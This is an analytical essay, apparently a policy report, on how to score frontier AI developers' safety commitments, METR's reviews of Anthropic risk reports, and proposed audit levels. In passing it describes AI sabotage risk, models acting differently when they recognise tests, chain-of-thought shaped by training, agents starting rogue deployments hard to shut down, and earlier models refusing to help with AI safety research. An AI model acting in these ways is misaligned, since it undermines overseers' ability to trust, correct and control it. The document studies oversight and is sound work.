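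Sources differ on how many of the twenty signatories failed to publish. Stelling and colleagues name six: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight. The difference is almost certainly IBM and Samsung, which METR lists separately. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document is the framework focused on severe risks that the companies promised, so eight is the better count. Samsung might object that it doesn't build frontier models, which the commitments define as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That would be a fair reason to mark some of the conduct promises as not applicable, but Samsung still promised to publish a document by a certain date.

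In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral defends its record on other grounds. It objects that the Future of Life Institute's approach penalises companies that release their weights, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. That may be a fair criticism of the index as a whole, but a company that releases its weights can publish a safety framework as easily as a closed developer can.

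A company can also publish a framework that omits parts of what it promised. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements each of the twelve frameworks contains, and some elements appear in far fewer than twelve.

| | Signatories (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | 12 |
| Framework includes capability thresholds | 9 |
| Framework also has conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 |

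Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA are the three without capability thresholds. This doesn't quite prove that they broke the promise to set thresholds, because the Seoul text also allows companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk. The six companies in the last row are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Rating the promise as written

Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on every criterion. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, 50% that it covers it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% that it meets the highest possible standard. The median company's weighted average was 18%.

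These zeros are less of a problem than the ones Wang and colleagues gave for missing documents, because Stelling and colleagues were assessing only what the frameworks contain, and they had the complete frameworks. If a framework never mentions internal audits, 0% is an accurate score for that item.

They gave lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will". Suppose one company writes that it will pause development when a model crosses a threshold, and another writes that it may consider pausing. If both continue past the threshold, only the first has broken its promise. A scorecard that counted only broken promises would reward the second company for being vague, and marking down "may" corrects for this.

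Meta scored 21%, slightly ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%, partly because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a wider range of safety practices, had given Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both results could be right, since a company can do more safety work than its framework commits it to.

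Stelling and colleagues also estimate how well a company could score by copying the best existing practice on each criterion. They took the highest mark that any of the twelve companies had achieved on each one, then averaged these marks with the usual weights. For example, if one company scored 80% on audits and 10% on thresholds, and another scored 20% and 40%, a company that copied the better of each would score 80% and 40%, or 60% on average. Across all the criteria, the result is 54%, three times the median. The criteria are demanding, since they were adapted from industries like aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices, but that doesn't fully explain the low scores.

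These marks are for making promises, not for keeping them, though the scoring scale can obscure this by referring to implementation. At 90%, for instance, implementation "appears complete, robust, and mature", even though the raters had only read a policy. A company that wrote an excellent framework and ignored it would do well. But Anthropic got no credit for the open-ended red-teaming (having people search a model for unexpected dangers) it had described in 2022, because the raters couldn't tell whether the practice had continued.

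The ratings also leave out the companies that published nothing. Mistral had no framework to rate, so it avoided last place, which went to Cohere with 8% for the framework it did publish. A ranking of all twenty signatories should list the non-publishers too, marked "no framework published". SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The authors disclose this.

Someone has to examine companies' internal practices to find out whether they follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether they do, and that Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews of their compliance. Anthropic's commitment covered only whether it followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic has put most of its framework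 into practice, but this is based on Anthropic's own answer to the institute's survey.

### When a model's safety report is late or missing

The results of a company's safety tests on a model usually appear in a model card or similar report, which isn't always ready when the company releases the model.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a case of a company not following through, because xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. On that promise, the charge looks fair. When people can already use a model, they have an obvious interest in knowing what the company's tests found. xAI's best defence would probably be that its framework was still a draft in July, or that it hadn't promised to share the results by launch day.

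The missing card does not show that xAI released Grok 4 without testing it. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before deployment, but its promise of transparency has no deadline. A company could finish its tests in June, release the model in July and publish the results in September. It would have kept its promise to test, but users would have had no way of knowing that until the results came out.

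A reviewer should therefore record when the model was released, when the report was published and when the tests were run. Suppose a company promises to publish a safety report with every new model, releases a model on 1 March and publishes the report on 12 April. A reviewer who checks on 15 March will write "unmet". One who checks in May might write "met", leaving no record of the six-week delay. "Met six weeks late" would be accurate on any date after publication. The reviewer should look for the test dates in the report itself. If the company ran the tests in late March, it did not assess the risks before deployment, however thorough the report is.

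Companies can also dispute when they must publish a report. One might label its first release "experimental" and argue that the report is due only with the finished version. The label shouldn't matter much if the public can already use the model, because the model can already do harm.

Some promises to publish have no date. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's current framework commits it to publishing a model spec, a description of how it intends its models to behave. By June 2026, Meta had not published a detailed one for its Muse Spark model. Since it still could, "unmet" would be premature, and a reviewer can write little more than "not yet published" and the date of the check. After a few years, "unmet" would become reasonable, but nobody can say exactly when.

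### When the company changes its promise

The Future of Life Institute says that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made pausing depend on what their competitors do. The institute's reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had conditions for halting both deployment and development. The institute's index doesn't cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

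The companies could argue that the Seoul commitments allow this. The introduction says that their "approaches", as detailed in the eight numbered paragraphs, may evolve as the science does, and one of the eight, Paragraph IV, contains the promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too risky. It seems more natural, though, to read the clause as letting companies change how they measure and reduce risks, but not whether they stop when the risks are too high. If companies could drop the promise to stop, it would mean very little, since they would be most tempted to drop it just when it applied. Paragraph VI also calls the earlier paragraphs "commitments" and has companies promise to adhere to them.

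Even on the more generous reading, companies must explain any change, with their reasons, in a public update. This is another promise to publish, so a company that makes a change without publishing an explanation breaks it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish sensible adaptation from backsliding.

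Reviewers must also decide which version of a promise to score. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them from February 2026 or later. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34% for version 2.2, from May 2025. The Future of Life Institute criticises Anthropic for walking back its pause commitments in version 3.0, so the 34% includes credit for promises Anthropic has since changed.

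Imagine a company that promises to pause if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. In March, it changes this to a promise to pause only if its main competitors pause too. There are at least three verdicts that a reviewer might need:

- *Unmet*, if a model crossed the threshold in January and the company carried on. The old promise was in force then, and changing it in March doesn't undo the breach.
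- *Replaced*, if no model crossed the threshold before March. The reviewer scores the new promise from March onwards and notes that it is weaker than the old one.
- *Withdrawn*, if the company deleted the old promise in March and put nothing in its place.

An outsider often won't know whether a model crossed the threshold in January. In that case, the reviewer should score the old promise "not assessed" and ask the company for the dates of its test results. A company that changes its promise shortly after an alarming test has more to explain than one that changes it when no recent test has raised concern. The new promise is also harder to check, since the reviewer needs to know what competitors are doing.

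Reviewers need to account for withdrawn promises, or companies could improve their scores by deleting whatever they are about to break. A company that keeps seven of its ten promises scores 70%, but if it deletes the other three and the reviewer drops them from the list, it scores 100%. Counting every withdrawn promise as unmet would be unfair in a different way, because a company that never promised to pause would score higher than one that promised and later changed its mind. The simplest solution is to leave withdrawn promises out of the score but print their number next to it, as in "7 of 7 met, 3 withdrawn". Reviewers have a better option for the Seoul signatories, because all twenty agreed to the same text. If a company removes the conditions for halting from its own framework, the reviewer can still score the framework against paragraph IV, which requires it to set out what the company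 will do when a model crosses a threshold.

The history of xAI's framework shows why that common text is useful. Stelling and colleagues report that the draft contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them when the model came out in July 2025. In August, xAI published the final version without those thresholds. xAI could say that a draft isn't a promise, but it had promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. Depending on whether the draft counts, xAI either released a model that had crossed its thresholds and then removed them, or missed the deadline by six months.

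## METR's reviews of confidential risk reports

Only a company's internal records can show whether one of its models had crossed a danger threshold by a given date. METR has seen records like these at Anthropic. Since October 2025, it has published reviews of several of the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The public versions of these reports leave out some passages or only summarise the evidence, but METR sees more and can ask questions.

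METR rates the main claims in a report rather than each of Anthropic's promises. Each claim gets three ratings, which cover how clearly Anthropic has presented its evidence, how well the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. METR can therefore agree with a claim but find the argument for it poor. The evidence rating, called "adequacy of information", drops when a little more information from Anthropic would clear up an ambiguity, but not when the evidence is too weak to settle the question. METR once rated the information on a claim "sufficient" and was still "uncertain" whether the claim was true.

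### The pilot

Anthropic's researchers wrote the first report as practice for duties the company might later take on under its safety framework. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

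According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from Anthropic's tests of how its models behave. It also received the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's framework.

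METR then asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist of ten assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly hide a dangerous capability. Another was that Anthropic had told METR everything researchers would consider essential for judging how capable the model could be. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR published the questions but couldn't publish the answers.

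A company could fill in such a checklist carelessly or dishonestly, so METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, and also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account didn't differ substantially from the checklist. One interview is weak evidence, and the risk of being contradicted by a colleague may have done more to encourage honest answers.

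METR also asked for more detail in five areas, and Anthropic changed its answer in one of them. That answer concerned how much pressure training had put on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Reviewers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and they learn less from it if training has shaped what the model writes. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

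Anthropic seems to have believed its first answer without checking it thoroughly, and nothing suggests that it was lying. But a reviewer who accepts company statements as proof, as Wang and colleagues did, would have recorded that answer and had no way to find out that it was wrong.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was low. But METR thought Anthropic was vague about which tasks some of its claims covered and too confident about what its behavioural tests could rule out. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and seventeen in an earlier version. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's objections between the two versions, so the published report was better than the one METR first received.

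### Four tests of a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions to the pilot report, and METR judged them by four tests. One redaction concerned how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Anthropic had estimated this in "effective compute", which adjusts for improvements in algorithms, and used the estimate to argue that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable.

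| Test | What METR asks | The compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company remove, and how much? | A technical detail, with the gap marked in the text |
| Justification | Is the public reason for removing it a good one? | Yes, because the detail could help competitors |
| Balance of interests | Is the redaction a reasonable compromise between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency? | Yes, but METR asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed |
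| Materiality | Did the missing information matter to METR's assessment? | Yes |

Anthropic followed the recommendation, and the public report now mentions that METR received such an estimate. Readers therefore know what kind of information is missing and that it mattered, but they don't know the figure. METR knows the figure but could not directly verify it, so readers have to trust both Anthropic's figure and METR's interpretation of it.

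METR's materiality test is worded too narrowly. It covers only redactions that are material to METR's *disagreements* with the report, but the compute estimate mattered because it helped METR agree. Readers have at least as much reason to want to know about hidden evidence that reassured the reviewer, and METR did tell them about the estimate.

The tests also cover only what the company removed from its report, not what it told METR in a message or a call. A company could get a perfect result by leaving everything sensitive out of the first draft, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. The section on automated research that METR reviewed in May 2026 had no redactions, but it relied heavily on internal evidence that Anthropic only summarised.

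### Opus 4.6 and the objections that disappeared

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the five passages it had removed from the public version, a draft of another internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two main objections. It thought that Anthropic put too much weight on its behavioural tests, because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It also found very little evidence about the most the model could do on its own, which Anthropic judged mainly from a small survey of its staff. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

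The redactions caused little disagreement. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR noted that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the safety label should also have mentioned operational security. METR thought that part of one passage could have been public with little harm to Anthropic. The redacted passages did not greatly influence its conclusions.

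Private answers had a larger effect on METR's reviews. When an answer led METR to drop an objection, METR left the objection in the review with the label "Issue resolved by private correspondence". For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR objected that the report didn't analyze the cause. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic privately told it something about the cause, but readers don't know what Anthropic said.

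In another case, readers learn enough to judge METR's rating for themselves. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. METR first called the lack of information about this scan a significant issue, then downgraded it to a minor one after Anthropic sent more details. METR reports that the scan failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that Anthropic checked that these looked no worse than the rest with a basic human review, which some readers may consider inadequate.

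Private information could also count against Anthropic. The company told METR that one of its published experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated what the model could do. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft review, and METR published a review of each version. The second, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the 3 March text, omits two significant issues and six minor ones that appear in the first, along with one already resolved in private correspondence. METR's overall conclusion stayed the same, but some individual ratings improved. For example, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's current training practices were unlikely to produce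 a model with dangerous goals.

METR recommends that people read the first review because it assesses Anthropic's original report. If METR published only the second review, a company could submit a weak report, let the reviewer find the mistakes, and receive a review that hardly mentions them. Both documents list the issues that METR removed, so readers can see what Anthropic got wrong at first and that it responded to criticism. Ä description such as "met six weeks late" similarly records both a delay and a result.

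### The missing survey answer

The staff survey mentioned above was also the main evidence in the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, describes a confidential supplement that METR received. It contained the survey questions, details of how Anthropic had followed up with the participants, an internal review, and some results from tracking whether AI was speeding up the company's research.

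The most important question in a survey of sixteen Anthropic employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

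It was already public that five people had changed their answers, but Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and counted them among those who did not believe the model met the threshold. METR proposed saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

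In this report's terms, coverage was 15 out of 16, or 94%, and either zero or one participants believed that the model met the threshold. Anthropic reported zero, resolving the missing evidence in its own favour, whereas Wang and colleagues resolve missing evidence against the company. The remaining answer made little difference to the result, but nobody outside the company could have known about it without access to the follow-up.

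METR had a more serious complaint about the survey's answer options. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%. If all sixteen employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher within three months, all of them would have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have truthfully reported a unanimous result even though a 40% chance is not very low. METR also noted that the survey asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see", which could nudge people towards low answers, and that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk.

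METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think that Anthropic's report adequately supported this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research.

A reviewer therefore needs to know exactly what the company promised. If it promised to keep the risk very low, METR's conclusion supports a verdict of "met". If it promised to demonstrate before release that the risk was very low, the same review points towards "unmet", because the demonstration was inadequate and much of the reassuring evidence appeared only after release.

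METR published two reviews in this case too, and told readers to prefer the original. The updated review gives Anthropic's presentation of the evidence a clean rating because METR expected the company to correct the sentence about the survey, although METR had not yet seen the correction in public.

### What a gap means in the Frontier Risk Report

Later in May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies had given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very hard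 to shut down.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information about them METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which is over 300 pages long according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made some minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information.

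A company could ask METR to remove a fact or make it anonymous. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the text does not note these removals.

If a fact about one of the four companies is missing from what METR published, METR may never have asked about it or may have thought it irrelevant, or the company may have refused to let METR publish it. METR also says that it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

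A hypothetical example shows how little the reader can conclude. Suppose METR learns 200 facts about a company, half of them flattering and half unflattering. Most are of no use in an industry-wide report, and METR wants to print 20 of each kind. The company approves 18 of the flattering facts but only 10 of the unflattering ones.

| | Flattering | Unflattering | Share unflattering |
|---|---|---|---|
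| Facts METR learned | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Facts the company refused to disclose | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| All facts missing from the report | 82 | 90 | 52% |

If readers know only that a fact is missing, the chance that it is unflattering is 52%. If METR marked every refusal, the chance for a marked gap would be 83%, though it would be lower if the company refused mostly for commercial reasons, since a trade secret can be flattering. Marking each redaction where it occurs, as Anthropic did in the pilot, therefore gives readers information that they can't get from a general statement about redactions.

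Readers who trust METR's judgement can infer from its statement that no unmarked redaction hid anything METR considered important to its conclusions. But those conclusions are about the industry, and a fact that doesn't affect them could still decide one company's score. If one of the four companies had promised to train all its engineers in a security procedure but had trained only half of them, METR could reasonably leave this out of a report on rogue deployments. A reviewer scoring that promise would then still have to mark it "not assessed".

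Facts reported without company names create a similar problem. If METR wrote that three of the four companies had trained all their engineers and one had not, a reader would know the score for the group, but the verdict for each company would still be "not assessed".

Readers also can't tell from the list of participants which companies refused. Any company could leave the pilot without public notice until it approved the use of its information. For example, xAI isn't among the four participants, but it may never have been asked, may have declined, or may have joined and then left. The four that remained were also the ones willing to have the results published.

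### Reviews since August 2026

In its next risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). (Misaligned models pursue goals their developer did not intend.) METR's *Updates* page lists reviews of the report's sections on misalignment (20 October) and automated research (5 November). Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low, presumably referring to the October review. That would match METR's pattern in the spring.

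From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff also assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, describes interviews and unprecedented access to internal data, including benchmark results for internal models and forecasts for future ones.

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted extensively, removing much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR responded with a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe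 without revealing what they covered.

METR acknowledges in the translated report that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts, who can't see this evidence, might therefore have interpreted it differently.

### Can readers rely on an invited reviewer?

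| Review | Could the company stop publication? | What did the company remove from METR's text? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | It reviewed the text first, on the informal understanding that it was checking for leaks | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Yes | Details in one minor issue, which METR reworded |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Yes | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, but it could withdraw earlier without public notice | Various details, mostly unmarked |
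| Assessment at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Not METR's overall conclusions about risk | Much of the key evidence |

A company that chooses its own reviewer can choose a friendly one, or none. In its current safety framework, Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free tokens (the units in which they charge for using them). Money is probably a smaller problem than access to companies' internal records. METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments in August 2026, so it could presumably pay for tokens, but it can't buy access to those records.

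METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the Frontier Risk Report, including the option to leave quietly, and gave it a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. A commenter on METR's online summary states the objection well, saying that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR replies that it stands by its conclusions regardless.

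The May review of the automated research section gives that reply some support, because it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which a reviewer anxious to please would be unlikely to do. But in all three reviews of Anthropic's reports up to then, METR had accepted the company's conclusion that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that a company is badly wrong about a serious danger, which is when the company would have the most reason to block a review or end METR's access.

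Because Anthropic could veto publication, METR secured the right to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If Anthropic had then blocked publication, people would have noticed that the review never appeared. The terms of the Frontier Risk Report improved on this arrangement by removing the companies' power to block the final text, but they weakened the earlier safeguard because a company unhappy with its private report could withdraw without the public ever knowing. An agreement without a veto would protect readers better if METR could also name any company that withdrew.

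Unlike financial audits, METR's reviews don't yet follow a published standard. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. A second outside reviewer with access to the same evidence would also help, especially where the evidence is ambiguous, because readers could at least see whether the two agreed.

For now, a public scorecard that relies on one of these reviews should name the reviewer and say that the evidence is private, as in "Met, according to METR, on evidence that Anthropic has not published". Readers can then see whose judgement they are trusting. If the entry said only "met", they would think they could check it themselves.

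## Proposed audit levels for frontier AI developers

Readers of METR's reviews must judge for themselves how thorough each one was. Brundage and colleagues propose labelling every audit with one of four levels. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system and mostly believes what the company says. At the highest, the auditor monitors the whole company continuously and should catch the company if it tries to cheat.

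They published the proposal in January 2026 with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works. The many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later chose as assessors. They know the work well, though their employers could also benefit if audits became standard. (Not every author endorses every claim.)

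### Why the audit covers the whole company

In a frontier AI audit, as the proposal defines it, a third party verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so a scorecard like Wang and colleagues' would not count as an audit. A frontier developer is one whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best, and the proposal focuses on closed developers.

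The authors want auditors to examine the company as a whole because an auditor can be right about one part and wrong about the rest. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor tests the best-known model and misses a riskier one that only employees use.
- The company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the tests, so the results no longer describe the product.
- Each component is safe alone but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm as part of an agent that carries out many steps.
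- The public product is well protected but the servers that store the weights are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

An auditor would therefore also look at the company's computing hardware and its governance. Records of computing use could reveal a training run that the company did not disclose. Interviews about who makes decisions, and under what pressure, help the auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents.

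However, a wider scope can make the measurements worse. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Brundage's co-authors, explains that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result. This variation is a serious problem for predictions about how AI systems will behave, but much less so for promises about how a company behaves, because an auditor can check, for example, who has permission to open a file without predicting what a model will do.

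### The four levels

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Could the company still deceive the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | One system through an API, with safety filters on or off, plus some internal documents and written statements | Most of what the company says about its practices | Yes, easily |
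| 2. Moderate assurance | Months at least | Several systems and some of their internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions, interviews with staff | That the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively lying | Yes, with a sustained cover-up, though the auditor could catch cherry-picked test results |
| 3. High assurance | Several years | All models in full, any process or decision, all relevant staff, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Only with great sophistication, for example by tampering with the monitoring |
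| 4. Very high assurance | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers or has broken well-studied cryptography | Only by such unknown means |

An audit's level describes how sure the auditor is of the conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. A company that advertises a "level 3 audit" has told its customers very little about its safety unless it also gives the conclusion.

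The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It roughly defines the most advanced as companies that have, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the state of the art. It leaves open who should eventually have to undergo level 3 or 4 audits, but recommends that the companies closest to the state of the art pilot level 3 soon and level 4 later. It says level 4 might one day be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

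Level 1 was already possible in January 2026, and the paper listed METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report among the first examples. It predicted that level 2 would become feasible in the first half of 2026, given work on protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. A leading developer could afford any of these. Its reluctance to share secrets and a shortage of qualified auditors are probably bigger obstacles than cost.

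### One promise at each level

Brundage and colleagues don't discuss the earlier example, the promise that only employees whose jobs require it can open the model weights, but their descriptions of the levels suggest how favourable a conclusion an auditor could reach about it.

| Level | Strongest favourable verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | Not assessed, with a note that the company has a suitable policy and says it follows it |
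| 2 | Met on the systems and dates examined |
| 3 | Met throughout the audit period, assuming that the monitoring worked |
| 4 | Met, even if the company tried to deceive the auditors |

A level 1 auditor would read the access policy and collect a written statement that the company follows it. By the proposal's own account, audits at this level cannot detect gaps between a company's documents and its practice. The statement could be sincere but wrong, as Anthropic's first answer to METR about its training was.

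A level 2 auditor can interview engineers and compare the policy with a sample of the actual permissions. Suppose the company stores copies of its weights on 40 systems, and two of these are open to people who shouldn't have access. If the auditor picks ten systems at random, the chance of missing both is 30/40 × 29/39, or about 56%. With 20 systems, it is about 24%. A clean sample is therefore modest evidence that the other systems are secure. If the company leaves a copy off its list, as the Pentagon left property off its books, no sample drawn from that list will include it.

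At level 3, the auditor can check all 40 systems, watch permissions change and search for unlisted copies. One of the main tools at this level is accounting for a company's computing power, but this is much better at revealing a secret training run than a secret copy, since copying a file takes very little computing. Brundage and colleagues give the example of somebody carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

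Level 4 adds records that the company can't secretly alter and rewards for employees who report a theft. Under the proposal, auditors at this level should detect a violation before it does significant harm. That may be too optimistic for theft of model weights, because nobody can get a stolen copy back.

An unfavourable verdict requires much less evidence. Even a level 1 auditor can score the promise "unmet" after seeing one incriminating permissions list, because companies rarely forge evidence against themselves. A short audit can therefore prove that a company broke this promise, but not that the company kept it.

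### What an auditor should write when evidence is missing

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state the audit's level, its conclusions, the reasoning behind them and any reservations. They also want it to list what the auditor excluded and why, and they give denial of access as one possible reason.

The proposal's sample conclusions become firmer as the level rises. After three weeks of testing through an API, a level 1 auditor writes that they "found no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A level 2 auditor writes that they reproduced the company's tests and "confirmed" that it followed its release procedure. The level 1 wording is risky for a promise like the one about weights. An auditor who had only read the policy could truthfully write that they found no evidence of unauthorised access, and many readers would take this to mean that the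 company had kept its promise. "We did not check who can open the weights" would be clearer.

The paper says auditors should make "adverse inferences" when a company denies access without adequate justification. It cites ISA 705 and AS 3105 as established practice, but neither standard lets an auditor treat a refusal as proof that the accounts are wrong. The standards support "adverse inference" if it means only withholding a good verdict, but not if it means assuming, for example, that the company gives too many people access to its model weights.

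The proposal tells auditors to disclose missing evidence but largely leaves open how to score it. It recommends arbitration for disputes over access but doesn't define an adequate justification for refusing access. It also doesn't specify what verdict an auditor should give when a refusal is justified, or when a claim has some support but not enough. It acknowledges that no generally accepted set of criteria for these audits is detailed enough yet.

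It is also unclear how much the public would learn about a refusal. The company's board and senior executives would get the full report, while outsiders would get a standardised summary of its scope, level and conclusions. The company could also publish its own summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. The proposal doesn't explicitly require either summary to mention every refusal, but an auditor could make this a condition of attesting to the company's summary.

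### What developers and evaluators want

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, is more cautious. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member firms use outside assessors "where appropriate". A company's own teams first assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then whether the safeguards are good enough. The Forum thinks outsiders can complement either stage by confirming the company's claims, making its methods more robust or supplying expertise it lacks.

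The developers reasonably argue that outsiders needn't repeat every test, and few people are qualified to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. But under this approach, the developer presumably decides when an assessment is appropriate. If a company publishes no outside assessment of its weight security, a reader can't tell whether it thought one was unnecessary or feared the result. A minimum audit level for every frontier developer, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would remove some of that doubt.

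Evaluators have their own industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, chaired by Transluce's Conrad Stosz. In its open letter of 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum calls on all frontier companies to embed evaluators and to let them examine serious incidents and the companies' internal practices as well as the models. Its minimum conditions include the following:

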